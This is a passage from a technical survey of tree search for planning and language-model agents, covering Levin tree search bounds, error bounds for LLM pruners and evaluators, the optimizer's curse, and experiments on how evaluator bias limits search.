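Ramanujan and colleagues looked for the explanation in the shape of the tree. They put winning strategies with only a few critical moves into artificial games and measured how long UCT took to find them. The time grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves and was roughly the sum of the times UCT needed to settle each critical choice in turn. They also found that averaging makes early mistakes slow to correct. Chess has many traps in which one wrong move allows a strong reply several moves later. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where searches of depth two and depth eight gave very different evaluations.

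They observe that when several moves are equally good, a search without an opponent can settle on one of them and put its remaining budget there. In a game, the opponent keeps switching between replies, which prevents the search from settling and makes its running time grow exponentially. A shopping task with many acceptable jackets and several routes to each should therefore be easier for UCT than a game of similar size.

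This reply explains past results well. The D-chain is an extreme construction, and most tasks have more than one path to success and scores that at least sometimes rise along the way. But the reply does not provide the missing guarantee, because nobody can know how deep the critical choices are before the search finds them, and one early choice that looks slightly worse than its alternatives can use up a budget of 50 simulations. Nguyen and Ramanujan instead recommend plotting UCT's accuracy against the number of simulations before deploying it in a new domain, to see whether the curve rises.

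## Levin tree search: a bound on effort from the model's own probabilities

UCT and PUCT use average scores to choose where to search, and misleading scores can delay them almost without limit. Levin tree search instead ranks unexplored states by their depth and the proposal model's probabilities, without using scores. This gives a bound, with no unknown constants, on the number of search steps needed to reach the goal. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues introduced it in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) for tasks with one agent, deterministic transitions and a goal that the program detects on arrival. They adapted it from Leonid Levin's 1973 method for searching through computer programs.

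### The algorithm and its bound

A node n in the tree is a sequence of actions. Its depth d(n) is the number of actions, and its path probability π(n) is the product of the probabilities that the proposal model gives them. The search keeps a list of nodes it has generated but not yet expanded. At each step it takes the node with the lowest cost

$$\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)},$$

stops if that node is a goal, and otherwise adds the node's children to the list.

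In the jacket example, Menu had a probability of 0.1, and PUCT first tried it in its thirtieth simulation. In Levin tree search, Menu has a cost of 10, so by the bound below the search reaches it within 11 expansions, regardless of what it finds under Query.

The depth in the numerator is necessary. Suppose one first action has probability 0.5 and leads to an endless series of forced steps, while a goal with path probability 0.25 lies two steps down a different branch. Every node in the series has path probability 0.5, so a search that ranked nodes by probability alone would never reach the goal. With depth included, the ratio of depth to probability rises along the series as 2, 4, 6, 8. The goal's ratio is 8, so the search leaves the series after at most four steps.

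Let d and p be the depth and path probability of the goal with the lowest ratio c = d/p. The proof that the search finds this goal within about c expansions has four steps.

1. Going down a path, depth rises and probability cannot rise, so cost never falls. The search therefore expands nodes in order of cost, and when it reaches the goal, every node it has expanded costs at most c.
2. The expanded nodes form a tree. A leaf ℓ of this tree also costs at most c, which means that d(ℓ) ≤ c·π(ℓ).
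3. Every expanded node except the root lies on the path to some leaf, and the path to ℓ has d(ℓ) nodes besides the root. The number of expanded nodes is therefore at most 1 + Σ d(ℓ), which is at most 1 + c·Σ π(ℓ).
4. Each node divides its probability among its children, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1. The total is at most 1 + c = 1 + d/p.

For a goal 20 steps deep, a proposal model that gives each correct step a probability of 0.9 gives the whole path a probability of p = 0.12, and the bound is about 165 expansions. If each step has a probability of 0.5, the bound is about 21 million. Lowering just one step from 0.9 to 0.01 raises the bound from about 165 to about 14,800.

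The D-chain shows how much this bound differs from the guarantees for UCT. At depth 20 with equal probabilities, AlphaZero's rule needs at least $2^{256}$ simulations, while Levin tree search needs at most 21 million expansions. In the five-step chain where continuing had probability 0.1, PUCT needed more than $10^{14}$ simulations, whereas the Levin bound is 500,000 expansions.

The bound is often loose because step 3 counts a shared ancestor once for every leaf below it. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) removes the double counting by setting each node's cost to the sum of 1/π over all nodes on its path, including the root. The number of expansions is at most this cost. For the 20-step goal, the bound is 73 expansions at 0.9 per step and 2.1 million at 0.5, which is exactly the size of the full binary tree. The bound also depends on where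 a low-probability step occurs. If the step with probability 0.01 comes last, the bound is about 800, and if it comes first, about 6,500, because every later node inherits the low probability.

No search rule can do much better than d/p expansions on every tree. Orseau and Lelis (2021) proved in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* that for any search algorithm and any proposal probabilities, there are trees on which the algorithm needs at least (d − 2)/p expansions. Improving on d/p requires a better proposal model or another source of information.

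### Compared with repeated sampling

The obvious alternative is to sample complete attempts until one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts succeed with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Sampling needs 1/p attempts on average, and each takes at most d steps, so the expected work is also about d/p. But sampling can take much longer than expected. For a single goal at depth 20, with a probability of 0.9 per step, eight attempts take 160 steps and succeed 65% of the time, while the tree search is certain to finish within about as many expansions. The table compares the two methods in this case.

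| Probability of each correct step | Levin bound d/p | Tighter bound | Sampling steps for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 56 | 37 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 165 | 73 | 480 |
| 0.7 | 25,000 | 4,200 | 75,000 |
| 0.5 | 21 million | 2.1 million | 63 million |

The tree search never repeats a step it has already taken. If the proposal model's probabilities depend only on the current state, the search can also skip a state it has already reached by a likelier route. But it has to store every node and keep the list sorted, whereas sampling stores only the current attempt.

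Sampling takes far less work than Levin tree search when many paths lead to the goal. Its expected work depends on the total probability of all successful paths, while the Levin bound uses only the path that gives the lowest bound. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a binary tree with equal probabilities in which half of the nodes at depth d are goals. Sampling needs about two attempts. Levin tree search must first expand all the shallower levels, which takes about a million expansions at depth 20. However, sampling needs a limit on the length of an attempt, and it never succeeds if the limit is too low. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by varying the limit in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, which adds a logarithmic factor to the work.

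They tested the methods on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, with a neural network as the proposal model. One sampled attempt per level solved 669 levels, and up to 200 attempts solved 881. Levin tree search solved all 1,000 with a similar total number of expansions, 6.6 million compared with 5.8 million for up to 200 attempts. Two levels accounted for 3.9 million of its expansions, as expected when effort grows like 1/p and the network gives a few solutions a very low probability. Mixing 1% random choice into the network's probabilities reduced the total to 5.0 million.

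### Adding an evaluator

Orseau and Lelis extended the algorithm to use an evaluator that estimates h(n), the number of steps still to go. Their policy-guided heuristic search multiplies the cost by a factor η(n) ≥ 1, for example

$$\eta(n)=\frac{d(n)+h(n)}{d(n)},\qquad\text{so that the cost becomes}\qquad \frac{d(n)+h(n)}{\pi(n)}.$$

They count the root as a step, so d is one larger here than above. The number of expansions before the search reaches the goal n* is at most

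$$\frac{d(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}\;\eta^+(n^*)\sum_{\ell}\frac{\pi(\ell)}{\eta^+(\ell)},$$

where the sum runs over the leaves of the explored tree, and η⁺ is η raised where necessary so that the cost never falls along a path. The sum is the benefit of the evaluator: large factors on wrong branches make it small. With a perfect evaluator that gives every wrong branch an infinite factor, the search expands only the nodes on the path to the goal. The factor η⁺(n*) is the price of errors on the right path. If h never overestimates the remaining steps, this factor is 1, and the bound is never worse than without an evaluator.

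The formula also limits the damage from a bad evaluator. If the evaluator inflates the cost of nodes on the goal path by a factor of at most 10, the bound grows at most tenfold. But pruning nodes based on the same scores could remove the path altogether.

The version with the stronger guarantee did not always perform best in tests. Orseau and Lelis also tried a more aggressive variant, which estimates the probability of the whole solution by assuming that the remaining steps will be about as likely as those so far. This can overestimate the search effort needed, so the variant loses the guarantee of never doing worse. On a five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle, the aggressive variant solved all 1,000 test problems, while the cautious version solved 4, plain Levin tree search 9 and PUCT none. On Sokoban, all three Levin-type methods solved every level, and the aggressive variant needed 1,522 expansions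 per level against 2,640 for plain Levin tree search. On path-drawing puzzles from the game *The Witness*, it needed more expansions than plain Levin tree search, 782 against 520. Each method trained its own networks from scratch, so these results reflect differences in learning as well as search.

Signs of partial progress can help even more than estimates of distance. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis proposed restarting the search from promising nodes and dividing the effort among the restarts. In the 20-step task with probability 0.5 per step, their bound is about 4,100 expansions, down from 2.1 million, if the search can recognize one correct halfway point. If it also flags 100 false halfway points, the bound is about 209,000. An agent might use a passed test or a completed subtask as a sign of progress.

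### What changes with a language model

In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) applied Levin tree search to language models. They treated each reasoning step as an action whose probability is the product of its token probabilities. This avoids the separate model calls that Tree of Thoughts uses to score each step. But several assumptions of the theorem become harder to satisfy.

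The theorem assumes that the search recognizes a goal when it reaches one. Pendurkar and Sharon's search stops at the first finished answer, so their version of the bound limits the effort needed to reach an answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A proof assistant can recognize a correct result exactly, but a shopping agent usually can't tell for certain that a jacket matches the instruction.

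The search also needs the model's probabilities, which an interface that returns only text does not supply. Prompting the model for a list of several next steps doesn't work either, because the probability of each item then depends on the items before it.

Different wordings of the same action are a more serious problem. Suppose a task takes five steps, and at each one the model has an 80% chance of writing the correct action, split evenly among ten wordings. Sampling is unaffected, because an attempt still succeeds 33% of the time and three attempts are enough on average. Levin tree search treats each wording as a separate action with a probability of 0.08, so the bound rises from 15 expansions to 1.5 million. The search itself also does far more work, because it takes equally likely paths in order of length and so expands all 11,111 correct beginnings of up to four steps before it tries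 any complete solution. Merging the wordings and adding up their probabilities would bring the bound back to 15, but this requires a reliable test of whether two texts mean the same action, and Pendurkar and Sharon remove only duplicates.

The bound guarantees nothing if the model gives the path to the goal zero probability, or if the search never samples that path. Pendurkar and Sharon sample at most three next steps per node, and their bound covers only answers in the resulting tree. With three samples per node, a particular 20-step path enters the tree only 7% of the time if each step has a probability of 0.5, and 98% of the time if each has a probability of 0.9. In Sokoban, one can guarantee every move a minimum probability because there are only four moves, but there is no comparable list of all possible sentences.

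When the tree is restricted to a few samples, one could rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The proof would still hold, because it only requires the leaves' probabilities to add up to at most 1, and the bound would be smaller. Pendurkar and Sharon advise against rescaling because three equally unlikely steps would each get a probability of one third and look better than a likely step elsewhere in the tree.

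### Results with language models

Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with guided depth-first search, which follows the best-scored step and backtracks only when it gets stuck. They tested four small models, with one to eight billion parameters, on block-stacking, logic and sorting tasks, and set the budget so that depth-first search could always finish an answer. Levin tree search was at least as accurate in all 28 combinations of task and model. The largest difference was on logic problems with Llama 3.1 8B, where Levin tree search scored 70.4% and depth-first search 49.0%. On sorting with the same model both scored 47%, and on twelve-step block-stacking Levin tree search scored only 6.5% and depth-first search 0%. These differences come from which answer each search finishes first, which the bound does not cover. The study did not test repeated sampling, which has the same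 expected effort as Levin tree search.

*Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) compares search with sampling on 458 theorems whose known proofs have two to five steps. With 256 sampled proof steps per theorem, repeated sampling proved 21.2%, best-first search 23.8% and MCTS 20.3%. Best-first search proved about 12 more theorems than repeated sampling. Ousherovitch and Tewari then trained the proposal model to maximize the chance of finding every step of a known proof when each step gets an equal share of the budget. This training puts less weight on steps that the model would soon sample anyway. The three results rose to 25.1%, 26.9% and 25.1%, so better probabilities helped at least as much as a better search rule.

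Their best-first search resembles Levin tree search but lacks its guarantee. It ranks a node by the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which doesn't necessarily fall as a path gets longer. Suppose the right first step has a probability of 0.4, and a wrong one has a probability of 0.6 and leads to an endless series of steps with a probability of 0.9 each. The wrong branch always scores at least 0.6, so the search never expands the right one. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses the logarithm of the same score by default, and *BFS-Prover* (2025) uses a version with an adjustable penalty for length. *LeanProgress* (2025) combines log-probability with a prediction of the remaining steps, much as Orseau and Lelis do, but it adds the two with fixed weights, and the theorem doesn't cover that sum. Such scores favor long proofs more than Levin's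 cost does, and this may be more useful in practice than a bound that is often far above the budget.

### Can a model learn to search by itself?

In all of these systems, a separate program runs the search. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn to run the search itself from rewards alone. Their agent starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every internal node has k children and one leaf is the goal. It sees only the current node's identity and whether that node is an internal node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move to any child or back to the parent. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and an illegal move, such as trying the same child twice, ends the episode.

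Yang and colleagues first constructed a small transformer that solves the task by depth-first search. It has two attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier in the text. One retrieves the moves the agent has already made at the current node and lowers their probability. The other reads the labels and sends the agent back up from a wrong leaf. When the agent has tried every child of a node, all downward moves have a low probability, so the agent goes back up.

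They then proved that policy gradient, a standard method of reinforcement learning, finds this solution in two stages. Training on trees of depth one teaches the agent to go back up from wrong leaves and avoid repetition. On deeper trees, its success rate is still only of order $1/k^{l-1}$ at depth l, because it doesn't go back up from an internal node after trying all its children. Training on trees of depth two corrects this. The agent then reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in any such tree up to a maximum depth L, where ε is an error rate fixed in advance. The number of training steps in the second stage grows like $k^L/\varepsilon^{1.1}$. In simulations with k = 3, the results on trees up to depth four broadly agreed with the theory.

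The proof covers a model much simpler than a working language model. Most entries of the attention matrices are fixed at zero, the representations of different nodes are exactly perpendicular, training uses exact average gradients, and the second stage of training changes only one of the four sets of weights. The labels are always correct, so the agent never has to judge whether an answer is right.

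The theorem guarantees that the agent will succeed, but not that it will do so efficiently. When every branch is equally likely to contain the goal, the agent searches in random order and may have to visit the whole tree, which has 3.5 billion leaves at k = 3 and depth 20. When some branches are more likely to contain the goal, the best policy tries them first. Yang and colleagues showed that a reward that shrinks with time favors this policy. They proved that their transformer can represent it, but the evidence that training finds it comes only from simulations. This policy is still depth-first, so it relies on every branch ending. On a website where the agent can keep clicking forever, it might never turn back, whereas the depth term in Levin's cost would eventually move the search to another branch.

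## An error bound for search with a language model as pruner and evaluator

Levin tree search has a simple bound because it ignores scores, but most language model agents rely on scores and also prune. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, analyzed a search in which a language model picks the few moves worth considering and scores the states where the search stops. Their bound has a separate term for each kind of error, so it shows which errors a larger budget removes.

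### The algorithm

The setting is a deterministic game, such as chess or Go, in which two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss. The program runs N simulations of MCTS from the current position, with three changes to the standard version.

1. At every position, the program considers only moves that the language model suggests. In the experiments it asked the model for the best move 20 times, and the different answers became the candidates.
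2. On the opponent's turns, the search takes the candidate with the lowest average score minus the bonus, because the opponent wants a low score.
3. After H moves by each player, the simulation stops and the evaluator scores the position.

The output is the average score of all simulations at the root. The theorem uses the polynomial bonus from the corrected analysis of UCT. To simplify the proof, it also assumes that every position has the same available moves and that pruning always keeps the same ones, which is not true of chess.

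### The bound and its two errors

Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of position s when both players play perfectly, $\widetilde V(s_0)$ for the search's estimate at the root, and $|\widetilde A|$ for the number of moves that survive pruning. The bound is

$$|\widetilde V(s_0)-V^*(s_0)| \;\le\; \widetilde{O}\!\left(\frac{|\widetilde A|}{\sqrt N}+\varepsilon_{\text{pruner}}+\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}\right),$$

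where $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. "Critic" is another word for evaluator, and its error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}=\gamma^H\varepsilon_0,\qquad \varepsilon_0=\max_s|\hat V(s)-V^*(s)|.$$

$\hat V(s)$ is the evaluator's score, and the discount factor γ applies once per pair of moves.

The pruner's error compares the best available move before and after pruning. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of move a to the player whose turn it is, with perfect play afterwards, and let A be the full list of moves. Guo and colleagues use a smooth version of the maximum,

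$$\text{LSE}(f,X,\tau)=\frac1\tau\ln\Big(\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}e^{\tau f(x)}\Big),$$

which approaches the ordinary maximum as τ grows. With τ = √N, the error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pruner}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_s\big|\text{LSE}(Q^*(s,\cdot),A,\sqrt N)-\text{LSE}(Q^*(s,\cdot),\widetilde A,\sqrt N)\big|.$$

This version can be above zero even if pruning always keeps the best move. With five of 30 moves kept and 2,500 simulations, the difference inside the maximum can reach 0.036, though it vanishes as N grows. The ordinary maximum gives a simpler measure and a simpler proof. Let δ be the most value that pruning costs the player to move at any position:

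$$\delta=\max_s\Big(\max_{a\in A}Q^*(s,a)-\max_{a\in\widetilde A}Q^*(s,a)\Big).$$

1. Where the simulations stop, the evaluator is off by at most $\varepsilon_0$.
2. One move earlier, the player takes the best of the surviving moves. If every score is off by at most e, the best score is also off by at most e. The missing moves add at most δ.
3. A pair of moves therefore adds at most 2δ, while discounting multiplies the earlier error by γ.
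4. After H pairs, the total is at most
$$\gamma^H\varepsilon_0+2\delta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1})\;\le\;\gamma^H\varepsilon_0+\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$
5. This would be the whole error if the search computed every maximum and minimum exactly. Since it only averages N simulations, there is a further error of order $|\widetilde A|/\sqrt N$, by the same induction as for corrected UCT.

Guo and colleagues instead compare the estimate with the value of the pruned game, in which both players can use only the surviving moves, and then compare the pruned game with the full one. In the first comparison, they measure the evaluator's error against perfect play in the full game, but the argument requires measuring it against perfect play in the pruned game. The derivation above avoids this slip and gives a bound of the same form.

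### More simulations shrink only one term

Suppose five moves survive pruning, the pruner's error is 0.05 and the evaluator's is 0.10. Ignoring constants, the bound is:

| Simulations | Search term, 5/√N | Pruner and evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.155 |

The total never falls below 0.15. The constants are large, as in corrected UCT, so the real search term would take far more simulations to become small.

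Pruning improves the bound at small simulation budgets. If all 30 legal moves stayed in the search, the search term at 2,500 simulations would be 0.60. Pruning to five moves lowers that term by 0.50 but adds 0.05 to the bound for the pruning itself. At 250,000 simulations the two effects cancel, and beyond that the pruned search has the worse bound.

Keeping the overall pruner error to 0.05 is hard because, by the derivation above, δ can be at most 0.0026 with γ = 0.99 and ten pairs of moves. Since δ describes the worst position, a model that removes the only winning move in even one position can make the bound useless, however good its suggestions are on average.

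The assumption about the evaluator is stronger still. Under perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. If these count as 1, 0 and −1 and there is no discounting, an evaluator whose error is below 0.5 on every position can be used to distinguish all three. A program with such an evaluator could play perfectly by looking one move ahead, so it would need little tree search. The same is true of a deterministic task with one agent, where a state has value 1 if some sequence of actions leads to the goal and 0 otherwise.

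Many evaluators for language models estimate the chance that the model will succeed from the current state, rather than $V^*$. If a solution exists but the model would find it only one time in ten, $V^*$ is 1, so a perfectly accurate estimate of the model's chance of success differs from $V^*$ by 0.9.

### Chess and Go in 2024

Guo and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In chess puzzles that ask for checkmate in a given number of moves, GPT-3.5 supplied the candidate moves. The search played each puzzle to the end, so it needed no evaluator. The table shows the percentage solved out of the 100 highest-rated puzzles of each length.

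| Method | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 | Mate in 6 | Mate in 7 | Mate in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and MCTS, 50 simulations | 74 | 67 | 19 | 24 | 37 | 43 |
| MCTS, 10,000 simulations | 33 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MCTS, 50 simulations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 10 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Pruning helped more than a 200-fold increase in simulations did. The paper does not explain why the combination did better on eight-move puzzles than on five-move ones.

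On a 5×5 Go board, the programs moved first in 20 games against an MCTS opponent with 1,000 simulations. Pruned search with 50 simulations won by 11.9 points on average. Unpruned search won by 1.3 points with 50 simulations and by 9.5 with 10,000. The language model alone lost by 8.0 points.

Only the full games of chess used a language model as evaluator. The search stopped at depth 10 and added a piece count to GPT-4's evaluation of the position. With a win worth 1 point and a draw ½, the search averaged 0.78, 0.73 and 0.47 points per game against the chess engine Stockfish at levels 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4 alone averaged 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, and unpruned MCTS with 100,000 simulations lost every game. Guo and colleagues did not test the pruner with the piece count alone, so it is unclear how much GPT-4's evaluations contributed.

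These are good results for the method, but they do not test the theorem. Guo and colleagues measured neither error, and their experiments used a larger exponent in the bonus than the theorem requires. With 50 simulations and five candidates, the search term alone is 0.71 before constants, on a scale where a win and a draw differ by 1. Guo and colleagues also mention a DeepMind model from the same year that reached grandmaster level without search after training on ten million games annotated by Stockfish, so for chess, at least, a better model could replace the search.

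According to the bound, the error in the estimated value should level off as the budget grows, but *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy can fall. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the Game of 24, AlphaZero-style search became less accurate beyond a moderate number of simulations, even though it explored more of the tree. The rule for selecting actions caused the decline. The revised search sampled candidates with random "Gumbel" noise and divided the budget by Sequential Halving, which gives the remaining candidates equal shares and drops the worse half after each round. Accuracy then rose steadily with the budget, with no change to the model. These results are consistent with the bound of Guo and colleagues, which applies to the estimated value at the root, not to the action the search finally chooses.

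### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

An agent can choose a move by estimating the value of each possible next position and picking the best, a step Guo and colleagues call straightforward. The resulting loss can be as much as twice the error in the estimates. Suppose the jacket agent has a 0.70 chance of success through Query and 0.52 through Menu, and each estimate is within 0.10 of the truth. The estimates could be 0.60 for Query and 0.62 for Menu. The agent would then pick Menu and lower its chance of success by 0.18.

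The loss from one choice can never exceed twice the largest error ε. If a is the best option and b the one with the highest estimate, then

$$V(a)\;\le\;\hat V(a)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\hat V(b)+\varepsilon\;\le\;V(b)+2\varepsilon.$$

The search therefore always chooses an option whose true value is more than 2ε above the others. If the total error for each next position is 0.25, as in the example with 2,500 simulations, one choice can lose up to 0.50 in value. With unlimited simulations, it can still lose 0.30.

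Losses can also add up over a task. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that an agent that always follows such estimates loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.10 this is 19.8, which is no restriction when the only reward is 1 for success. Without discounting, T choices can cost up to 2εT. Five choices with ε = 0.10 could therefore lose everything, while with ε = 0.01 they cost at most 0.10. This is the worst case, in which the errors favor a wrong option at every step.

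Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still be far from succeeding. If the goal is 20 steps away and γ = 0.8, reaching it is worth only about 0.01, so a policy that never reaches it loses almost nothing.

In practice nobody can compute ε, since that would require the true values, but the scores can reveal some errors. In a deterministic task with a single reward at the end and no discounting, a state is worth at least as much as any state the agent can reach from it. If a click leads from a page with a score of 0.3 to one with a score of 0.7, at least one of the two scores must be off by 0.2 or more. A search could run this check on every node it expands, but the check would miss a branch on which all scores are too high by the same amount.

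### Why the highest score is usually too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

For n equally good options with independent normal noise, one can calculate the size of the effect exactly. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the highest score is too high by an average of

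$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results: 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. For two options there is a short derivation in *Valuing Winners* (2026). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. The sum averages zero and the distance averages $2/\sqrt\pi$, so the result is $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564$.

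Suppose 100 jackets each have a 0.5 chance of matching the instruction, and the evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The top score will be about 0.75. Picking that jacket does no harm, because the others are no better. But if the agent buys only when a score exceeds 0.7, it will usually buy a jacket that has an even chance of being wrong. This becomes more likely as the agent looks at more jackets.

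The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. If the options are equally good, the chosen one is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. If neighboring options are one standard deviation apart, it is overrated by 0.54, and the choice is correct 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

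This bias affects best-of-N directly because it keeps the highest score. MCTS reduces the bias by averaging scores, but it also sends more simulations to branches whose first scores were too high by chance. A uniform error bound like $\varepsilon_0$ would limit the bias, but normally distributed noise has no such bound, and the largest error grows as the search scores more states. An evaluator with a small average error can therefore have a large $\varepsilon_0$.

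Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward the value expected before seeing it. If jackets' true chances vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in the scores has the same standard deviation, the correction moves each score halfway to 0.5, so a score of 0.75 becomes 0.625. The correction doesn't change the order of the options when all scores are equally noisy, but it can change which option is chosen when the search has scored some more often than others.

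### Averaging removes noise but not bias

Another remedy is to score each option several times and take the average. If the noise in each score is independent, the standard deviation of the noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of scores, so 25 scores per option reduce it to a fifth. But evaluators also make systematic errors, which averaging doesn't remove. For example, a language model may always overrate confident wording.

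Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the systematic error varies between options with a standard deviation of 0.05. If each option is scored once, the best-scoring of 100 equally good options is overrated by 0.28 on average. Averaging 25 scores per option reduces this to 0.135. More scores can't reduce it below 0.125, because averaging doesn't remove the systematic error, and the search still favors options that the error overrates.

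*Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (Yu, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that shows the difference. GPT-5 graded the output of 30 programs for optimization problems, half of them correct, five times each on a scale from −1 to 10. It gave a 10 every time to all 15 correct results and to four of the 15 wrong ones, although its instructions included the correct number. Averaging more grades would not separate those four from the correct results.

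They also report that correct results outscored wrong ones in 80 to 87% of pairs, which does not fit this, because it would mean that two or three wrong results got full marks in each round. Either way, the grades were highly repeatable and some were wrong.

### A regret bound against the evaluator's own scores

Yu and colleagues used this kind of grading to guide a tree search called MCTS-RDP, which writes programs for optimization problems described in words. It splits each description into context, objective and constraints, and a language model proposes an instruction for each part. A path through the tree is a complete plan, which the system turns into a program and runs. A language model scores the output, and UCT uses the scores to decide which plan to try next.

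The paper claims that the regret of this search grows only logarithmically with the number of simulations T. But it defines a plan's true value as the evaluator's average score, so regret is measured against the plan with the highest average score. Suppose plan A produces a correct program 90% of the time and has an average score of 8, while plan B does so 40% of the time and averages 9. A search that always chooses B has zero regret, but each of its simulations is 50 percentage points less likely to produce a correct program than if it had chosen A.

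The proof does not establish even this weaker claim. It treats the scores below a node as independent, the kind of assumption that invalidated the original proof for UCT. It also leaves out a case that the proof for UCB1 covers, in which both averages are accurate but the inferior option still has a large bonus.

The bonus is also too small for the scale of the scores. UCB1 uses a constant of √2 for payoffs between 0 and 1, so it would need about 15.6 for scores that span 11 points, but MCTS-RDP uses √3. With that constant, the inequality in the proof guarantees only that the chance of a misleading average is at most about $t^{-0.05}$ after t simulations, or 0.71 at t = 1,000. UCB1's proof requires a bound of $t^{-4}$.

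A correct bound of this size would still be irrelevant to the experiments, which used three simulations per search. For a gap of one point, the formula allows at least $242\ln T$ visits to an inferior option, which is less than the total number of simulations, $T$, only when $T$ exceeds about 1,800.

The results are mixed. On 100 linear programming problems, at least one of three simulations was correct for 82% of the problems, compared with 78% for three independent attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. The search used nearly five times as many tokens. On 50 hard problems about wireless networks, it found the optimum for 66%, while no competing method found it for more than 4%, but it used at least 35 times as many tokens as any of them. The evaluator also had access to the correct answer while it guided the search, and that answer would not be available for a new problem.

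### What a statement about success would need

Turning such a regret bound into a guarantee about success requires a link between scores and correct results. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. For each option a, let m(a) be its average score and q(a) its chance of producing a correct result, and suppose the two never differ by more than b. By the same reasoning as in the 2ε argument, the success lost in one simulation is at most the regret in that simulation plus 2b. Over T simulations, the loss is at most

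$$R_T+2bT,$$

where $R_T$ is the regret measured in scores. Even if $R_T$ grows only logarithmically, the second term grows in proportion to T. With b = 0.05, a search of 1,000 simulations can lose 100 successes to the evaluator's bias alone.

If the agent finally uses the option from a randomly chosen simulation, its chance of success is at least

$$q^*-2b-\frac{\mathbb E[R_T]}{T},$$

where q* is the success chance of the best option in the tree. With q* = 0.80, b = 0.05 and an average regret of 0.10 per simulation, that is 0.60.

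A regret theorem supplies only the last term, and for a tree its proof must allow for dependent scores, as the proof with the polynomial bonus does. The value of q* depends on the proposal model's coverage and on pruning, which is safer with an error margin calibrated on solved tasks. The evaluator's bias b has to be measured on tasks with known answers. Its average accuracy isn't enough, because the search tends to select options that the evaluator overrates. If a plan always led to one of the four wrong results that received full marks, b would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

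## Experiments on search with learned evaluators in mathematics and SQL

Guo and colleagues' bound includes the evaluator's error as an unknown, so its practical meaning depends on how accurate evaluators are. Experiments on tasks with known answers can measure this accuracy and compare tree search with best-of-N when both use the same evaluator. In three such experiments, published between 2024 and 2026, tree search gained less than its designers had hoped. Two teams traced the shortfall to the evaluator and one to the selection rule.

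### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from 2023, as the proposal model. It wrote database queries in the language SQL to answer English questions, 400 from a collection named Spider and 300 from a harder one named Bird. It also wrote Python programs to solve 500 GSM8K problems. Best-of-N, which the paper calls re-ranking, used five complete programs. A second method, iterative correction, had the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds. Tree search repeated these steps:

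1. Take the partial program with the highest score so far.
2. Sample possible next steps, each of which is one SQL clause or one line of Python.
3. Let the proposal model complete the program from each new step.
4. Score the completed programs, and give each step the highest score among its completions.
5. Stop as soon as the list of scored programs contains a complete one.

This search has no bonus for rarely visited branches, so UCT's convergence theorem does not apply to it.

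Chen and colleagues simulated the evaluator so that they could control its accuracy. They first computed a true score s from the known answer. In mathematics, s was 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. In SQL, s measured the overlap between the first five rows of the program's output and those of the correct query's output. The simulated evaluator then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

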